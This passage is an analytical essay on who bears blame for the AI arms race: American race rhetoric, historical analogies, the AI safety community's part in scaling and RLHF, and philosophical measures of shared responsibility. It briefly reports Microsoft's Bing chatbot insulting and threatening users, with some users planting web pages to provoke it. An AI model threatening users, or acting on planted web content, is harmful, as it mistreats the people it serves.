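Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival both that it must race too to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible. There is a little evidence of this. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

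American policy may provoke China more than American rhetoric does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States restricts technology, China retaliates, and each side responds with harsher measures. Chip restrictions may slow Chinese AI but also persuade Beijing that it needs its own chips.

The best objection is that there is little sign that American race talk has started a Chinese race. Nine years after the talk began, even its critics say China is not racing to AGI. The talk may matter less than they fear, or it may need more time to have an effect, since it turned to AGI in earnest only after ChatGPT. China might also respond mainly to what American companies build. In that case, more careful speeches in Washington would change little, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still hurry to keep up with each other.

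Another objection is that a rival may not notice or believe that a country is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that countries have other options, such as cooperating or threatening to sabotage a project that goes too far. But they admit that such threats could lead to war and that cooperation requires each side to check what the other is doing.

Race talk can also speed up AI development at home, even if the rival never reacts. In 2024 a campaign backed by Andreessen's firm told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. According to Lawfare, later advertisements used China to argue for blocking state AI laws altogether. The evidence for this domestic effect is stronger than the evidence for China's response, although companies would have opposed many of these rules anyway.

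### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia.

In 1942, however, German leaders decided not to attempt a bomb during the war. The United States began the Manhattan Project that same summer, largely out of fear of Germany, and for more than two years it raced against a country that was not trying to build a bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project because of Hitler, left when he learned there was no German bomb. Hardly anyone else left, and the United States tested its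 first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

The project also helped create a real rival in the Soviet Union, which the original warning had not been about. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the American project.

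Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb. Shortly before his death, he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was his "one great mistake", though he thought the danger from Germany partly justified it. He was probably too hard on himself. He could not have known in 1939 what German leaders would decide in 1942, and his letter led at first to only $6,000 for research. British calculations in 1941 did more to persuade the American government. The people in charge in 1944 are easier to criticise, because they had evidence that the reason for hurrying had gone.

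The fear of a missile gap had less justification. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies warned that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians and journalists repeated the warning, and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, but much of his evidence came from secret spy flights. By autumn 1961, satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles, while the United States had dozens.

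Kennedy's government nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force after the Cuban missile crisis and overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. American missiles were not the only reason, but the gap Kennedy had warned about did eventually appear. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev shares the blame. A country can frighten its rival by exaggerating its own progress, even if the rival's hawks don't exaggerate the threat, and Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

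China resembles the Soviet Union during the missile gap more than Germany after 1942, though neither comparison is exact. In both the Soviet and Chinese cases, the rival was real and people exaggerated how far it had got or what it was trying to do. Unlike Germany after 1942, China has strong companies in the field and no intention of leaving it. But while analysts could eventually count Soviet missiles, they can't determine the Chinese government's intentions by counting data centres.

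### When a speaker is to blame

A speaker is more to blame for arms-race talk if the claim was false or overstated, if it influenced decisions, if the speaker could have foreseen that it would provoke the rival or speed up their own side, or if the speaker stood to gain from it. Standing to gain from a claim does not make it false, but it gives the speaker more reason to check for mistakes and a weaker excuse for missing them.

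Altman's 2017 warning seems to have been false, and he made it while asking for money. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman deserves criticism for the warning, but little blame for the race between nations, because there is no sign that the government acted on it.

The 2021 commission has a better defence. It was right that China had ambitious plans, and its case for more research did not depend on China building AGI. It was also very influential, and some people who worked on export controls had ties to it. If those controls pushed China towards a race, the commissioners contributed to that, but their warning was defensible and concerned a real competitor.

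The 2024 commission recommended a race to AGI without showing that there was an opponent. Its members could easily have foreseen how China would interpret a Manhattan Project. Fortunately, the proposal had little effect on American policy at first.

Aschenbrenner is harder to judge. His claim was mostly a forecast that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, which nobody could have disproved in 2024. He also argued, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to make AI safe. They object that he assumed China would not attack before America gained such a lead, and that American leaders would choose to use it for safety. His essay reportedly influenced people in Washington, and its call to race was hard to miss. His fund gave him a financial interest in the future he had predicted, but someone who sincerely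 believed the forecast would also invest in it.

The strongest reply to such criticism is that people have a duty to give accurate warnings. If China really were about to build a superintelligence that it could not control, an expert who kept quiet for fear of provoking a race would be doing something worse than exaggerating. Einstein's 1939 letter was such a warning. But the duty covers only what the evidence supports. Someone who gives a warning should say how uncertain it is, and should withdraw it just as publicly if the evidence no longer supports it.

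People can warn accurately of a race without recommending one. Ferguson describes a race between superpowers and fears where it will lead. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to AGI, as a prediction and without endorsing the race. Either account can contribute to a race if readers take it as a reason to hurry, but its writers would be to blame only if they had been careless with the facts or with how people were likely to use what they wrote.

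Governments cannot describe a race without advocating it as easily as historians can. When a president says that the United States is in a race, his claim may be right or wrong, but he is also telling officials, companies and the Chinese government what his country intends to do. Unlike a historian, he can also help end the race he is describing.

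## The charge that the AI safety community sped up AI

The AI safety community has warned about AGI for longer than almost anyone else, but its members also helped build the systems that started today's race. Critics say these members gave ideas and introductions to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, scaled up language models, developed the training method behind ChatGPT, brought OpenAI's approach to DeepMind, and then founded another frontier lab.

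The fullest statement of this charge comes from an insider, Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI and published *What just happened?* in August 2026. He writes that the community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI can do), but that its researchers did a great deal for capabilities and little for alignment. He does not claim to know whether this made the world worse. He thinks that some people tend to bring about the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls pessimization, and that nobody should trust them with great power. Someone could agree with him about that even if they believe that faster AI did no harm.

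### Yudkowsky's ideas and introductions

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who expects AGI built with current methods to kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He meant this at least partly as praise, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

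The AI safety community helped DeepMind a little. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel around the time of a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised, but Hassabis had long been planning to approach Thiel and would probably have succeeded without help. The conference may have mattered more than the introduction, because in 2010 few other events brought rich investors together with people who wanted to build AGI.

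There is better evidence that the community's ideas influenced OpenAI. Three months before he emailed Musk about a new lab, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Musk had also praised and which develops arguments Yudkowsky had been making for years. Without these arguments the two men might still have founded an AI company, but they would have had less reason to care who controlled AGI.

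Suppose a diver tells a village that a wreck offshore is full of silver and unexploded mines. She begs everyone to stay away, but some villagers buy boats to go after the silver. She has contributed to what happens next, but she had good reason to warn them, and the boat owners ignored what she said about the mines. Yudkowsky can make the same defence, since the founders accepted his claim that AGI would be enormously powerful but rejected his claim that they did not know how to make it safe.

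The defence is weaker if the diver also plans to fetch the silver herself. In the discussion of Ngo's first post in the series, also called *What just happened?*, Wei Dai, a veteran of the community's debates, pointed out that Yudkowsky's institute had for years planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team. People who heard about the plan could easily conclude that the right response to the danger was for someone trustworthy to build AGI first, and several founders thought they were that person. Ngo replied that the institute's plan at least failed harmlessly. The institute never got past the first step, which was to work out the theory.

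### Scaling up language models

Alec Radford and Sutskever, who were not safety researchers, did most of the work on the first GPT model, from 2018. Amodei, who oversaw AI safety work at OpenAI, then pushed for much larger successors. In 2019 he told Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to "have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher there, supported him. Irving told Mallaby that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

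This was a reasonable argument for a somewhat larger model, because nobody can study how well a model understands human values if it can't stay coherent for more than a paragraph. But the argument doesn't explain why OpenAI needed the largest model it could train. As Ngo understands it, Amodei was also trying to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

The larger models also helped OpenAI raise money. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft who needed persuading before the company first invested. In April 2019 some of OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer questions, though imperfectly. He was impressed enough for the $1 billion deal to go ahead, and Microsoft then supplied the processors for GPT-3.

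Not all safety researchers supported scaling up language models. Mallaby names Christiano, Amodei and Irving among those whose "aggressive scaling" started a race. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI.

Amodei also did not act alone. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all backed the plan for GPT-3 for their own reasons, so OpenAI would probably have built larger models without him, though perhaps more slowly, since some of his colleagues argued for increasing model size in smaller steps. Other labs would have built them too. Ngo rejects Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone. If Ngo is right, Amodei only changed when large models were built, and Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 suggests a shift of between one and eighteen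 months.

Amodei was also the senior author of the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed every lab that larger models would be predictably better. Ngo originally cited its publication as a sign that Amodei would not hold back even work that directly sped up AI. One reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim, admitting that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position on the team. Cottier's central estimate is that others would have needed about six months to make the discovery themselves, so the delay was more than a token one. The paper still helped OpenAI's rivals, but its publication is poor evidence that Amodei was reckless.

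### What RLHF added to ChatGPT

In 2017, Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a method for teaching an AI to do things that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A program learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do what that program rated highly. People had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did.

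This was the start of RLHF. Christiano, Irving and others saw it as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people could not check unaided, for example by having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, to a first approximation, the next step never happened. OpenAI instead used RLHF to make language models follow instructions, which led to the InstructGPT models. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done little of this work differently.

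Another forerunner of ChatGPT was WebGPT, which answered questions by looking things up online. John Schulman was working on it at OpenAI by 2021, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. They reasoned, roughly, that a model that could check facts would be more honest. Someone who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and its question-and-answer format, and a researcher who was there described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

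RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT's success is harder to judge. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that the method was not very important commercially, because imitation learning (supervised training in which a model copies examples of good answers) works nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues.

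Ngo doubts this because of OpenAI's own results. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo assumes the larger model had supervised training, which would make this a direct test of Christiano's claim. But the abstract of the InstructGPT paper calls it simply GPT-3. If it was the ordinary version, the test measures the combined effect of supervised training and RLHF, because the smaller model had both. Beth Barnes, who also worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected that the smaller model had been trained to please similar raters, so it may have learned their particular tastes. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might considerably shrink the apparent hundredfold advantage.

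A second comparison is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no RLHF and became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening its users. Habryka concluded that the next best method after RLHF produced a chatbot no company could sell. However, Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to training. It could search the web, where some users planted pages to provoke it, and Microsoft had released it in a hurry.

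Hassabis's testimony may be more useful, because he had no stake in this dispute. DeepMind used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow, and he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. Afterwards he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing RLHF with raw language models, so he did not say how far imitation alone would have gone. RLHF probably made ChatGPT noticeably more polite and useful. It is unclear whether a slightly less polite version would have alarmed Google just as much.

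Christiano also thought that without this research, Schulman's team would probably have tried RLHF anyway or found something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and recalled that defenders of the research used to say it probably wouldn't happen without them. These defenses conflict, because if others would have developed RLHF just as soon, the research did little good as well as little harm. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's history compared this sort of reasoning to accounting fraud, in which people take credit for the good effects of speeding up AI and treat the bad ones as inevitable.

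Christiano's strongest argument is that a safety community that refused to work on any problem whose solution might make AI more useful would have little engineering experience, and would struggle to apply a better alignment method if it found one. Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that studies how to supervise AI, adds that researchers have to try the simple method first, because otherwise they can't tell whether a complicated one is any better.

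Even so, they could have waited to work on RLHF. Christiano has said that he expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If he had known this, he could have left RLHF until others needed it. This honest mistake about timing partly excuses him. He also thought the best case against the community concerned its members' role in training large language models and had little to do with RLHF.

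### Irving's move to DeepMind

In October 2019 Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, which had paid little attention to GPT-2. Hassabis believed that language was of limited use to an AI that had no experience of the things words describe. Irving circulated a memo called "Language Is Enough", arguing that people had already put their experience of the world into words. According to Mallaby, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". He knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, and although he could not say so openly, he urged his new colleagues to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led the work on Sparrow.

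Irving's case is one of the clearest examples of one person intensifying a race. He persuaded OpenAI's rival DeepMind that it was behind and brought expertise it lacked. The main doubt is whether DeepMind needed him, because GPT-3, which OpenAI published seven months after he arrived, convinced DeepMind to spend more on language models. His influence may help explain why DeepMind then matched GPT-3 in seven months while Meta took almost two years.

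People at DeepMind gave a safety argument for the change to language models. The lab had been training agents by trial and error in simulated worlds, and an AI that learns from human writing seemed less likely to develop alien goals. Marks still thinks that language models are the safer path. Ngo suspects that the argument was a rationalisation, since researchers at all three leading labs first built language models and then added the trial-and-error learning they supposedly feared. This isn't strong evidence of insincerity, because someone can reasonably fear an AI that learns everything by trial and error and still accept a little of it in a model that has mostly learned from people.

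Irving has since moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. Explaining why, he wrote that safety work in labs also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### The founding of Anthropic

When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, the safety community gave them money as well as encouragement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long paid for AI safety research, led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported many of the same causes, invested about $500 million. (A court later convicted him of stealing his customers' money.)

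"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", Anthropic's first paper, says that most earlier alignment research was either narrow or speculative, and that language models were now good enough for researchers to tackle the problem directly. Ngo finds this absurd because there was no such assistant for Anthropic to make safe, so the company built one, the predecessor of Claude, in order to have something to align.

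Ngo also points out that Amodei's work on GPT-3 helped create the competitor that Anthropic now has to keep up with. Amodei can hardly cite pressure from OpenAI as if he had no part in creating it. In August 2026 Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier. Coxon left the following month and accused Anthropic of racing.

Anthropic's defenders reply that some other company would have taken its place and cared less about safety. In the discussion of Ngo's first post, one reader argued that Anthropic had done more alignment research than a substitute would have, and that it would probably support a pause. Amodei called for a slowdown a few weeks later, which fits that prediction, though he did so only after Anthropic had become one of the leaders.

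It is doubtful that Anthropic displaced another company, but it joined a field that was filling up anyway. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, compares models using Epoch AI's index of overall ability. On that index, Meta's best free model was one point behind Anthropic's best in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 equalled OpenAI's o3. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have faced competition from Google, Meta and xAI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team adds far more danger than the fifth, so by that model Anthropic's founders would be responsible for less of the harm than OpenAI's.

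### Careful people in powerful places

Nearly everyone accused here has said that it is better for careful people to work at the frontier of AI than to leave it to careless ones. The claim is plausible, but it depends on whether careful people change what their employers do.

Safety-minded employees have sometimes changed how AI companies behave. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff recalls that around 2018 the company coached researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as science fiction. The safety team was able to publish more freely after colleagues lobbied for months, and the arrival of Irving and other safety researchers helped. Marks mentions larger benefits: today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, they reason in text that people can read, and they can help with research whose results are hard to score. Safety researchers may have contributed to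 each of these, although Ngo attributes most of it to luck.

The record at OpenAI is less encouraging. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the community's largest funder, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. The grant was large for a lab with revenue of $13 million the year before, and its main purpose was to gain influence over safety. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists OpenAI's internal battles and counts only two wins for the safety side, Musk's departure and the defeat of a plan to free the company from its non-profit. The second needed pressure from two state attorneys general, Nobel laureates and former employees.

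Working inside an institution may also change people more than they change the institution. Ngo believes that researchers failed to notice when their leaders misled them because they feared alienating OpenAI, a fear he admits he shared. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, Ngo publicly objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways".

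According to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, Christiano will serve on its safety committee. The committee has the formal power to halt a release. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices. Readers then asked whether, when he left OpenAI in 2021, he had signed its non-disparagement agreement. He had signed it and had never said so publicly. He replied at length, and one reader who had shared the worry found his explanation reasonable.

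Another reader suggested a division of labour, in which some thoughtful people give up speaking publicly so they can reason with powerful institutions, and others stay independent and speak freely. That could work if outsiders know who has given up what. As long as Christiano's agreement was secret, people could mistake his silence about OpenAI for approval.

### Work that nobody did

Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment group in Prague, pointed out in a comment on *What just happened?* that people get no credit for the steps they don't take. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and how to improve them, for example by giving them space to think, much as people use a whiteboard. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising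 money, though its funding has since grown. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have become larger and its members richer and better known.

He added that even the people Ngo admires for their integrity mostly joined a lab first. Daniel Kokotajlo became a prominent critic by leaving OpenAI, and if he had been wiser and never worked there, he might have struggled to get attention. Someone replied that a few million dollars is a poor reward for helping to kill everyone you love. Kulveit didn't disagree, but doubted that most people could keep turning down money and status for years without finding reasons to believe that the tempting job was the right one.

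It is hard to credit people for withholding important ideas, because anyone can claim to have done so. It is also unclear how much withholding them achieves. Members of EleutherAI, the group that had tried to replicate GPT-3, knew early on that models do better when they write out their reasoning. One person who had urged the group not to publicise this said in 2026 that the effort might have made no difference, and that they were not sure they would do it again.

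Still, Kulveit's point should make people cautious about judging the community by its best-known members. If those who sped up AI became prominent and those who refused stayed obscure, the community will look more guilty than it was. The community may also have contributed to the problem by giving money and attention to the people who joined labs.

### Whether a loose movement can be to blame

The AI safety community has no membership list, no leader and no procedure for making decisions, so some philosophers would say it is a mistake to blame it. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and called the idea of collective guilt barbarous. On his view, critics should name individuals, such as Amodei, Irving or Karnofsky, and say what each did wrong.

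Virginia Held disagreed in a 1970 article about groups with no organisation. She imagined strangers on an underground train who watch one passenger attack another, although together they could easily stop him. She thought the group could be responsible for failing to act, since any reasonable person could see what it should do. In a harder case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building, and he dies while they argue about how to free him. No particular plan was obviously right, but Held thought they could be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one.

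The AI safety community was more like Held's passers-by than the passengers, because its members disagreed in good faith about whether to join labs, study large models or stay away from both. But they shared funders, conferences, online forums and sometimes houses, so they could have settled on some common rules much more easily than strangers could. For example, they could have agreed to publish what they expected from a lab before joining it, and to resign if it did not deliver. By Held's standard, they can be criticised as a group for not trying harder to agree on such rules.

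The AI safety community can reply that organising would have achieved little, because it had a few hundred people when Google, Meta and Microsoft employed thousands of AI researchers. It could also point out that alignment is much harder than making AI more capable, so even a well-run community might have advanced capabilities more than alignment.

Judgments of the community also depend on what it is compared with. In the discussion of Ngo's history, one participant thought that without a safety community, alignment would be in a worse state for any given level of AI. Another expected that alignment would be in a better state if the same people had refused to do capabilities work. Both could be right. The first view counters the accusation that the community was worse than useless, while the second supports the accusation that it broke its own plan.

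Most people in the community never worked on GPT-3 or RLHF, so we can infer little about them from a verdict on the group. Its funders are easier to judge because they made deliberate choices with a lot of money. Open Philanthropy paid for a seat on OpenAI's board and got little for it, though in 2017 it was reasonable to hope for more. Amodei and Irving did the most to speed up the race, and Christiano's public silence is the hardest part of his record to defend.

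The community's early warnings do raise the standard for these people. An engineer who joined OpenAI in 2019 because language models were interesting may have written the same code as a colleague who joined to prevent human extinction. But the colleague had read about arms races and knew what was at stake, so he had a stronger duty to ask whether his work would make a race worse. He also tried to reduce a danger that the engineer ignored, and it would be perverse to think worse of him for that. He mainly owes an honest account of what he expected and how it turned out. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing such an account of RLHF, though Ngo finds it defensive, and says that hardly any of the community's other influential figures have written one.

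## Dividing blame among many contributors

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, Google's managers and the AI safety community can all blame one another for the race. If they all contributed, we can't divide the race into the shares each of them caused just by estimating how much better things would have been without each one. Those separate effects don't add up to the total effect.

Suppose that the founding of lab A prompts the founding of labs B and C. A lone lab would not rush, so A by itself would not bring AGI forward. Without A, the other two would have no effect. A and one other lab together bring AGI forward by 12 months, and all three bring it forward by 18. If A had never existed, AGI would arrive 18 months later. If just B or just C had been missing, it would arrive 6 months later. These three effects sum to 30 months, although the labs together brought AGI forward by only 18.

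Christiano objected that the effects people credit to ChatGPT, GPT-3 and other events would add up to more than the total to be explained. That can happen even if every estimate is correct, because some of the months of acceleration required two or three labs, and the method counts those months in full for each lab.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation so that the shares add up to the total. To apply it here, we imagine the labs arriving one at a time and count the months each adds when it arrives. A lab's Shapley value is the average number of months it adds over every possible order of arrival.

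| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The averages sum to 18. If we used only the labs' actual order of arrival, A would get no blame, which is absurd because A started the race. Averaging avoids this, but it includes orders that could never have happened, such as B and C arriving before the lab that prompted them.

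Suppose that any two of three labs are enough for a race. Removing any one lab would still leave a race, so the labs' but-for effects sum to zero. If the labs enter one at a time, the second one always starts the race. Each lab is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley share of one third.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses Shapley values to divide a group's blame among its members. It relies on a theorem that no other method meets three requirements: the shares add up to the whole, members in the same position get the same share, and a member who contributes more to the blame of every possible group gets more. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes an alternative that relaxes the first requirement to gain other advantages, so requiring the shares to add up to the whole is a choice.

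Shapley values have two drawbacks when applied to the AI race. First, they require an estimate of the outcome for every combination of labs, which means 7 estimates for three labs and 1,023 for ten. Nobody knows, for example, how soon AGI would arrive with DeepMind and Anthropic but no OpenAI. Second, they measure effects and ignore fault, so a nurse who filled her car before a night shift would get a share of the responsibility for a petrol shortage.

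### How close an act came to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures how close an act came to deciding the outcome. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

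The table applies three measures to a race that either happens or doesn't.

| Labs in the field | Labs needed for a race | But-for effect of each | Shapley share of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The degrees of responsibility in the second row sum to 1.5, so they are not shares of a whole. They may be closer than Shapley values to how people assign responsibility, since *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports a rough match.

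Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should expect before acting. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose a founder thinks there is a 30% chance that a new lab will be decisive in starting a race, a 30% chance that it will be one of five labs when any three would be enough to start one, and a 40% chance that there will be no race. The founder's degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.4. We can calculate this from the founder's actual beliefs or from those a better-informed founder would have had, and a critic will usually prefer the second.

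Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima, but to decide whether he acted wrongly, we would have to consider what else he could have done.

### Contributions that seem too small to matter

The philosopher Derek Parfit's argument in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* implies that an engineer would be mistaken to feel blameless just because their share of the responsibility is tiny. Parfit imagined many torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of many victims. No victim can feel the difference that one button makes, but together the buttons cause agony. If imperceptible effects did not count, none of the torturers would be doing anything wrong.

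In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) also describes many drivers who fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. An engineer who brings AGI forward by an hour is in a similar position, because the effect on any one person is trivial but there are eight billion people. An act that raises the risk of human extinction by one in a billion causes eight deaths on average. The same reasoning applies to the lives that an earlier AGI might save. So Parfit's argument shows that the engineer's hour matters, but not whether it counts for or against the engineer.

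Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore such effects, and cites people whom the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal may have harmed very slightly. But she finds Parfit's main arguments for this conclusion highly questionable. One common doubt is whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing. That doubt matters less for AI, because having an hour less for safety research is a real loss of time, even if a small one.

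Contributions that make no difference at all are harder to condemn. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the problem for people who judge acts purely by their consequences. Such an act seems wrong because of what happens when enough people do the same, but the act itself has no bad consequences. In Parfit's example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In 1984 he thought that each man acted wrongly because of what they did together. By 1988 he thought we need only look at each man separately. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe that his shot would kill, and that is enough to blame him. If they had agreed that both would shoot, each was wrong to agree, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely.

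Parfit also considered people who expect others to do enough harm without them. If they would lose nothing by holding back, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, they should hold back. Labs can reply that they would lose a great deal. They then have to weigh that loss against the chance that others would follow, and it is not enough to say that others would probably have raced.

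Parfit was just as critical of dividing up credit. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes the weight of four people to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you left, a fifth person would take your place at the lift. The view that Carter, in *Dilemmas*, calls "share-of-the-total" implies that you should stay, because your share of the hundred lives would be 25, which is more than ten. But if you leave, 110 people live instead of 100. A safety researcher choosing between a famous lab and a neglected problem should likewise ask what would happen without them, and ignore the share of the lab's achievements they could claim.

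### Avoiding a part in the outcome

For Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The person chose freely.
2. The choice contributed to the outcome, by the NESS test.
3. The person had a reasonable alternative that offered a better chance of not contributing.

The third condition requires that the person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, even if they could not have prevented it. In one example, two snipers shoot the same victim, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but he is responsible because he could have avoided being one of the killers.

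Braham and van Hees apply this to herders who share a pasture. Each gains by grazing more cattle, and together they ruin the land. No herder could have saved the land alone. But if each could have avoided contributing to the damage by keeping a smaller herd, without letting a family starve, everyone whose cattle contributed is responsible.

By this standard, being powerless to stop the race does not excuse a lab. It would have to show that staying out, or going more slowly, was more than anyone could reasonably ask. Braham and van Hees describe a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint and later learns that the thief used it in a bank robbery. Nobody would demand that the driver risk death to prevent this. Labs that held back would usually have lost money, staff and influence, which is a real sacrifice but not comparable to risking death. Anthropic accepted some of that loss in 2022 when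 it kept Claude from the public.

A weakness of these conditions is that they hold a founder responsible for a race if they join it and make it safer, but not if they stay out and let a reckless competitor take over. It is therefore better to treat the conditions as a test of who has to justify their part in a race, which some people may be able to do. Braham and van Hees also assume that everyone knows what each combination of choices would lead to, so we still have to ask separately what a founder could have foreseen.

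### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Braham and van Hees do not say how much responsibility each person bears. They note that Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 against treating responsibility as shares of a fixed total, and some simple cases support him.

A lifeguard sees a swimmer in trouble but keeps reading, and the swimmer drowns. Now suppose a second lifeguard also saw the swimmer and kept reading. If the blame for a death were a fixed sum, the first lifeguard would be only half as much to blame for doing the same thing. He could even have reduced his blame in advance by persuading his colleague to ignore the swimmer too.

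Another of Parfit's examples suggests that blame is not a fixed sum. A torturer's nephew visits on a holiday and presses a button on the machine after his uncle tells him that lightning has already half charged it. If blame were a fixed sum, the nephew would have to bear all of it, since nobody can blame lightning. On an ordinary day he could share it with the torturers who had charged the machine, even though he would be doing the same thing to the victims.

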